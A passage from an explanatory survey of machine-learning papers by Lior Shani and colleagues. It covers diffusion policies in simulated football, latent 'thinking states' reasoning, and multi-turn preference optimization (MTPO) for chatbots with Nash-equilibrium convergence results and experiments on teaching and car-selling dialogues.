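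The last test was simulated football, where the policy chose the moves of all the players it controlled. The table gives win rates in full 11-against-11 matches after two different amounts of training.

| Method | 1 billion steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, reverse KL | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion, forward KL | 98.1% | 68.5% |
| Multi-Agent Transformer | 91.3% | 10.2% |
| Multi-Agent PPO | 53.9% | 4.8% |
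| Choosing for one player after another | 33.1% | 0.0% |

The forward version learns much faster, but a badly chosen λ can make its policy too certain too early and then cause it to collapse. Ma and colleagues recommend the forward version when data or computing power is scarce, and the reverse version when simulation requires few resources.

Shani is ninth of the ten authors, and the paper credits Shani and Tennenholtz with equal supervision. Its sources for mirror descent include Shani's 2020 paper on trust regions and the later work on neural networks.

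### Thinking while reading

Language models solve hard problems more reliably if they write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought, but the extra text takes time to generate. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do some of this reasoning while reading the question. Ido Amos did the research as an intern at Google. Shani is the sixth of seven authors, and Szpektor is the last.

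The model reads its input in chunks, typically of a few tokens each. After each chunk, a small added network can write a brief thought, such as "10 × 12 = 120", or nothing. A second network compresses the thought into a fixed number of vectors, which the model adds to its representation of the next chunk. Later thoughts can therefore build on earlier ones without lengthening the text the model has to process.

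The training is supervised and uses no reinforcement learning. For each example, a stronger model or a simple program marks the earliest point in the question at which each step of the solution can be worked out. If a coin shows heads and then Alice and Bob each flip it in turn, the thought "tails" belongs after Alice's flip and "heads" after Bob's. Because the correct thoughts are known in advance, the model can train on all the chunks at once. Earlier methods that use hidden vectors as thoughts must process the steps in sequence, which makes training about ten times slower when there are ten steps.

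When answering, the model first processes the whole question as if no thoughts were needed. It then finds the first chunk that produces a thought and repeats the process from there. Three such chunks require four passes, regardless of the question's length.

The clearest success was in tracking parity, the coin problem with many flips. The researchers trained 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on sequences of up to 10 flips, then tested them on sequences of 10 to 100. The new method was right 98% of the time, compared with 12% for chain-of-thought. Guessing would score about 50%, so the chain-of-thought model probably often failed to give a valid answer. On a harder task with several changing numbers, the new method scored 34% and chain-of-thought 7%. Training on up to 40 steps raised those scores to 98% and 88%, narrowing the gap.

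The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for grade-school mathematics and for questions that require combining two facts. The table gives the results when the necessary facts were in the training data, with speeds relative to chain-of-thought. Coconut and iCoT are earlier methods for reasoning without written steps.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: speed | Two facts: accuracy | Two facts: speed |
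|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 60.5% | 1.0 | 54.8% | 1.0 |
| Thinking States | 42.2% | 2.7 | 54.9% | 1.2 |
| Direct answer | 34.1% | 5.6 | 33.5% | 1.9 |
| iCoT | 34.0% | 5.7 | 28.8% | 1.6 |
| Coconut | 32.7% | 3.1 | 33.7% | 1.1 |

In mathematics, the new method achieves less than a third of the accuracy gain that chain-of-thought provides over direct answers. One reason is that the question often comes only at the end of a problem. In one example, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The model calculated that 30 units were empty in the whole building, but the correct answer was 2, the number of empty units on each floor.

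Amos and colleagues tested this explanation by putting the question first in every problem the model had got wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 42.2% to 48.7%. They did not retest the problems the model had already solved, so measured accuracy could not fall even if the new order would have made the model get some of those wrong.

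## Learning from preferences between whole conversations, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 summarization work relied on a model that could check a summary against its source. Most conversations can't be checked this way, so developers train chatbots on people's judgments. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) extended this training from single replies to whole conversations, using the mirror descent proofs from Shani's doctorate.

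Lior Shani, Aviv Rosenberg and Asaf Cassel contributed equally to the paper, which has 13 authors and appeared at NeurIPS 2024. Three of the others, Rémi Munos, Bilal Piot and Daniele Calandriello of Google DeepMind, had already worked on learning from preferences without turning them into scores.

### Scores and cycles

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score replies. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies that score highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

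Turning choices into scores requires an assumption, usually the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It holds that every reply has a hidden score r, and that people prefer reply y to reply z with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must therefore prefer A to C 88% of the time.

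A group's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. What a reward model learns then depends on which comparisons are in its training data. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the fitted scores predict that people prefer A to C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

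Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* that cycles often appear when researchers average the preferences of a population. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Doubly robust alignment for large language models* that many RLHF algorithms are highly sensitive to a wrong preference model, and give Bradley-Terry as an example.

When preferences run in a cycle, no reply is best, but there is still a policy, called a Nash equilibrium, that no other policy beats more than half the time. A policy that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always gives C. A policy that picks A, B and C with equal probability wins exactly half of its comparisons against any policy, so it is a Nash equilibrium. In 2023 Munos and colleagues made the equilibrium the goal of training. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches it by mirror descent, using a preference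 model that estimates the probability that people prefer one reply to another. Nash-MD handles only single replies.

### Why the whole conversation matters

One way to apply RLHF to a conversation is to ask raters to compare two replies at every turn. Shani and colleagues argue that these judgments can mislead, because a reply's quality depends on what comes later. Users normally want a direct answer, but a chatbot that lacks the information to give a good one may do better to ask for more details. A rater cannot tell which choice was right without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the response. Similarly, a seller's high asking price may look like a mistake but be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

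In their model, the state is the conversation so far and the action is a complete reply. The user's response leads to the next state. After a fixed number of turns, H, the rater compares two finished conversations that began with the same prompt. The model also covers agents that use software tools, where programs give the responses.

### How MTPO works

In Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the current policy generates two conversations from the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that one is better than the other. The algorithm uses these probabilities to estimate Q-values, then updates the policy with a mirror descent step in every state.

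The Q-function for a given reply is the probability that the finished conversation beats another one by the current policy, minus α times the policy's expected KL divergence from the reference policy over the remaining turns. The other conversation starts from the first turn rather than from that reply, so the comparison covers everything the policy might have done, including conversations that never reached this point.

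For example, a chatbot might receive an ambiguous request. The conversation ends well 50% of the time if the chatbot guesses what the user means, and 90% of the time if it asks first. The judge always prefers a conversation that ends well to one that doesn't, and chooses at random if both or neither end well. A policy that asks half the time and guesses otherwise ends 70% of its conversations well. Against this policy, a conversation that opens with the question wins 60% of comparisons, and one that opens with a guess wins 40%. These win rates are the Q-values of asking and guessing, leaving out the KL penalty.

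With step size η, the new policy in each state maximizes

expected Q-value − α × KL divergence from the reference policy − (1/η − α) × KL divergence from the current policy.

The solution makes each reply's new probability proportional to

(reference probability)^(αη) × (current probability)^(1 − αη) × exp(η × Q).

Suppose α = 0.1, η = 2, and the reference policy also asks half the time. The first step raises the chatbot's probability of asking from 50% to 60%, and the second raises it to 67%. The opponent improves along with the policy, so both Q-values fall, but the gap between them stays at 0.2. The probability of asking approaches 88%, where the pull towards the reference policy balances the gain from asking more. With α = 0.2, it would approach only 73%.

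Shani and colleagues also described a variant, MTPO-τ, in which a blend of the current and reference policies plays against itself. Nash-MD works the same way when extended to many turns, so they saw that it is also a form of self-play. The blend takes extra computation because the program has to keep a second policy.

Multi-turn RLHF uses the same steps but replaces the preference model's output with a learned Bradley-Terry score for the finished conversation. It converges to the best policy for that score. The score stays fixed during training, whereas in MTPO the value of a conversation changes with the opponent.

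### The convergence theorem

With exact Q-values, Shani and colleagues proved that MTPO approaches the unique Nash equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. After t updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium policy and the current one, measured over whole conversations, is at most

32HB² / (α²(t + 1)),

where B is the largest possible size of a Q-value. Doubling the number of updates roughly halves the bound. The result applies to the latest policy, while many methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all the policies so far approaches an equilibrium.

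The proof has the same structure as Shani's 2020 work on trust regions. The divergence over a conversation is the sum of the expected divergences at each turn, so Shani and his co-authors could analyse a separate mirror descent problem in each state and add up the results. Each update with step size η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − αη but can add an error proportional to η²B². Larger steps shrink the distance faster but can add larger errors, so the theorem uses a step size that falls roughly as 1/t.

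The bound has large constants. For ten turns, with α = 0.1 and B = 1, it is 32,000/(t + 1). The paper's limit on B also grows as the reference policy's smallest probability shrinks, and a language model assigns most long replies a tiny probability. According to Google Research's summary of the paper, the proof covers the case in which the algorithm is given both the preference model and a description of how the environment responds.

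The version for language models uses a neural network to estimate one value per turn. It also drops the penalty for moving away from the current policy, keeping only the one for leaving the reference policy, so the theorem does not directly apply to the version the researchers tested. They argued that the remaining penalty keeps training stable, and the Nash-MD team had made the same simplification. They still expected the missing penalty to help, as it had in the 2020 experiments of Tomar and colleagues, but left testing it to future research.

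### Education Dialogue and Car Dealer

For the main experiment, Shani and colleagues created Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. Google's model Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations. Each student has a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, which the teacher does not know at first. In one sample about the periodic table, a student who learns by discussion gives up because the teacher insists on lecturing. In another, the teacher agrees to try a discussion and the student understands.

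The researchers trained two smaller models on these conversations, one to play the teacher and one to play the student, and then improved the teacher with reinforcement learning. Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences, following instructions to favour clear and enthusiastic teaching and students who feel free to ask questions. For single-turn RLHF, a model compared two replies at the same turn by their likely effect on the whole conversation.

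The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's conversations, based on 1,000 conversations per comparison. The paper gives two slightly inconsistent figures for one result, and the table includes both.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 93.1% or 95.1% |
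| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ against the model before reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Single-turn RLHF against the model before reinforcement learning | 79.4% | 70.5% |

For the smaller model, judging whole conversations improved RLHF only a little, and most of the improvement came with the switch to MTPO-τ. For the larger model, both changes brought large improvements.

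The size of the advantage depends on the judge. In a broader comparison of eight methods, with the smaller Flan-T5 XL as judge, MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF only 58.8% of the time. Plain MTPO beat multi-turn RLHF 56.7% of the time, and MTPO-τ beat plain MTPO 56.1% of the time. The authors suspect that the blended policy helps because it is more random, so its two conversations differ more and the judge's verdict is more informative.

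Aiming for a Nash equilibrium did not help when the feedback was on single turns. In comparisons judged by Flan-T5 XL, single-turn RLHF beat single-turn Nash-MD 62.8% of the time. Shani and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate preference models, because Nash-MD moves further from the reference policy than RLHF does when following them. The eight methods also fit a single ranking without cycles, so the experiment supports the new algorithm but does not show that cycles were the reason for its success.

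Results on Car Dealer, a task from the existing LMRL-Gym set of language tasks, support the same conclusion. A model with 770 million parameters plays a dealer who tries to sell a car for the highest price. The sale price is the true score, and the researchers generated preferences from it with the Bradley-Terry model, so the preferences cannot form cycles. The table gives average rewards over five training runs, with 95% margins of error of 0.2 or 0.3.

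| Source of feedback | Training on rewards | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Live feedback from the true price | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Models learned from preference data | 53.2 (RLHF) | 58.6 |

With live feedback, MTPO came within about 2% of training directly on rewards, although its only feedback was which of two conversations was better. With learned models instead of live feedback, it beat RLHF by 10%, even though the assumption behind RLHF was exactly right. Shani and coauthors suggest that a preference model may generalize better than a reward model.

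Shani and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. They used simulated users and small T5 models, and no human raters judged the conversations. Gemini Ultra, applying the researchers' definition of good teaching, both supplied the training preferences and chose the winners, so the results show how closely each method matched Gemini's judgments. Simulated users can also act out of character. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reduced such inconsistency by more than 55% by training the simulated users themselves.

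### Feedback at every turn, and more players

Wu and colleagues, at EPFL and UCLA, object that a single verdict at the end does not show which steps were good. In their version of the game, a preference model compares the two conversations at every turn, and each player tries to win as many of these comparisons as possible. Their main algorithm, OMPO, also extrapolates from the last two rounds of feedback to predict the next.

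They proved that OMPO comes within ε of an equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε, and gave the number for MTPO as proportional to 1/ε². Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 100 updates at the faster rate and 10,000 at the slower. The MTPO rate is consistent with the theorem for MTPO, because a KL divergence proportional to 1/t still allows win rates to differ by an amount proportional to 1/√t. However, OMPO's guarantee is for an average over all updates, while MTPO's is for the latest policy. In small grid worlds with exact values, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while a simpler algorithm by the same team needed 2,000.

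Wu and colleagues compared OMPO with other methods that judge complete conversations, but did not run MTPO. They trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o mini rate its replies in MT-bench-101, a test of multi-turn conversation. OMPO raised the average score from 6.22 to 6.78 out of 10. SPPO, which learns from the win rates of complete conversations, reached 6.58.

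When they chose a reply by its effect on all later turns instead of the current turn alone, the model improved slightly faster at first but ended up about equally good. This challenges the case for looking ahead, but the result may not hold for tasks like the ambiguous request, in which an early question changes what the user says next.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the Nash approach from two players to many. The policy learns from its margins against several opponents at once, again by mirror descent with the KL divergence. Its average regret shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. The paper generalizes INPO, another two-player method, and does not test MTPO.

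### Single ratings and curious agents

Comparisons are laborious because someone has to read two replies to the same prompt. Users far more often give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single reply. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) proposed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), a way to learn from such ratings, in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. Shani is one of the paper's 18 authors, and Munos and Piot are among its four equal contributors.

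DRO starts from a property of the best policy under a KL penalty of weight τ. For every prompt and reply, that policy satisfies

rating − V = τ × log(new probability / reference probability),

where V is a value for the prompt, roughly the rating one would expect. DRO trains one network for the policy and another for V to make the squared difference between the two sides as small as possible. With τ = 1, a rating of 1 multiplies a reply's probability by 1.65 if V is 0.5, but by 0.61 if V is 1.5, because the same rating is then disappointing. The method is offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of replies and writes no new ones during training.

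Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO, an earlier method for single ratings that assumes the same V for all the prompts in a training batch. With the language model PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO's replies won 63.4% of comparisons with 770 million parameters and 57.5% with 3 billion. When a single network both learned V and generated replies, instead of a separate network for each, DRO's share of wins against the starting model fell from 76.6% to 55.5%. Richemond and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested few tasks and only small models. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) credits DRO with avoiding a drawback of DPO, the most popular offline method for learning from comparisons, and proposes another offline algorithm for multi-step reasoning.

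A chatbot may also need to learn about the person it is talking to. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for learning about the user to multi-turn RLHF. Shani is fourth of the five authors, and Natasha Jaques of Google DeepMind and the University of Washington is last. During the conversation, a user model predicts the user's traits, and the agent earns the bonus by making the predictions more accurate. For example, if the agent's question raises the predicted probability of the user's true type from 0.4 to 0.7, the agent earns 0.3. Training requires the true traits, which are available when the users are simulated.

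Wan and colleagues report that the bonus significantly improved personalization in a conversational recommendation task. In an educational setting, it helped the agent adapt to different learning styles and generalized better than ordinary multi-turn RLHF, without making the conversations worse.
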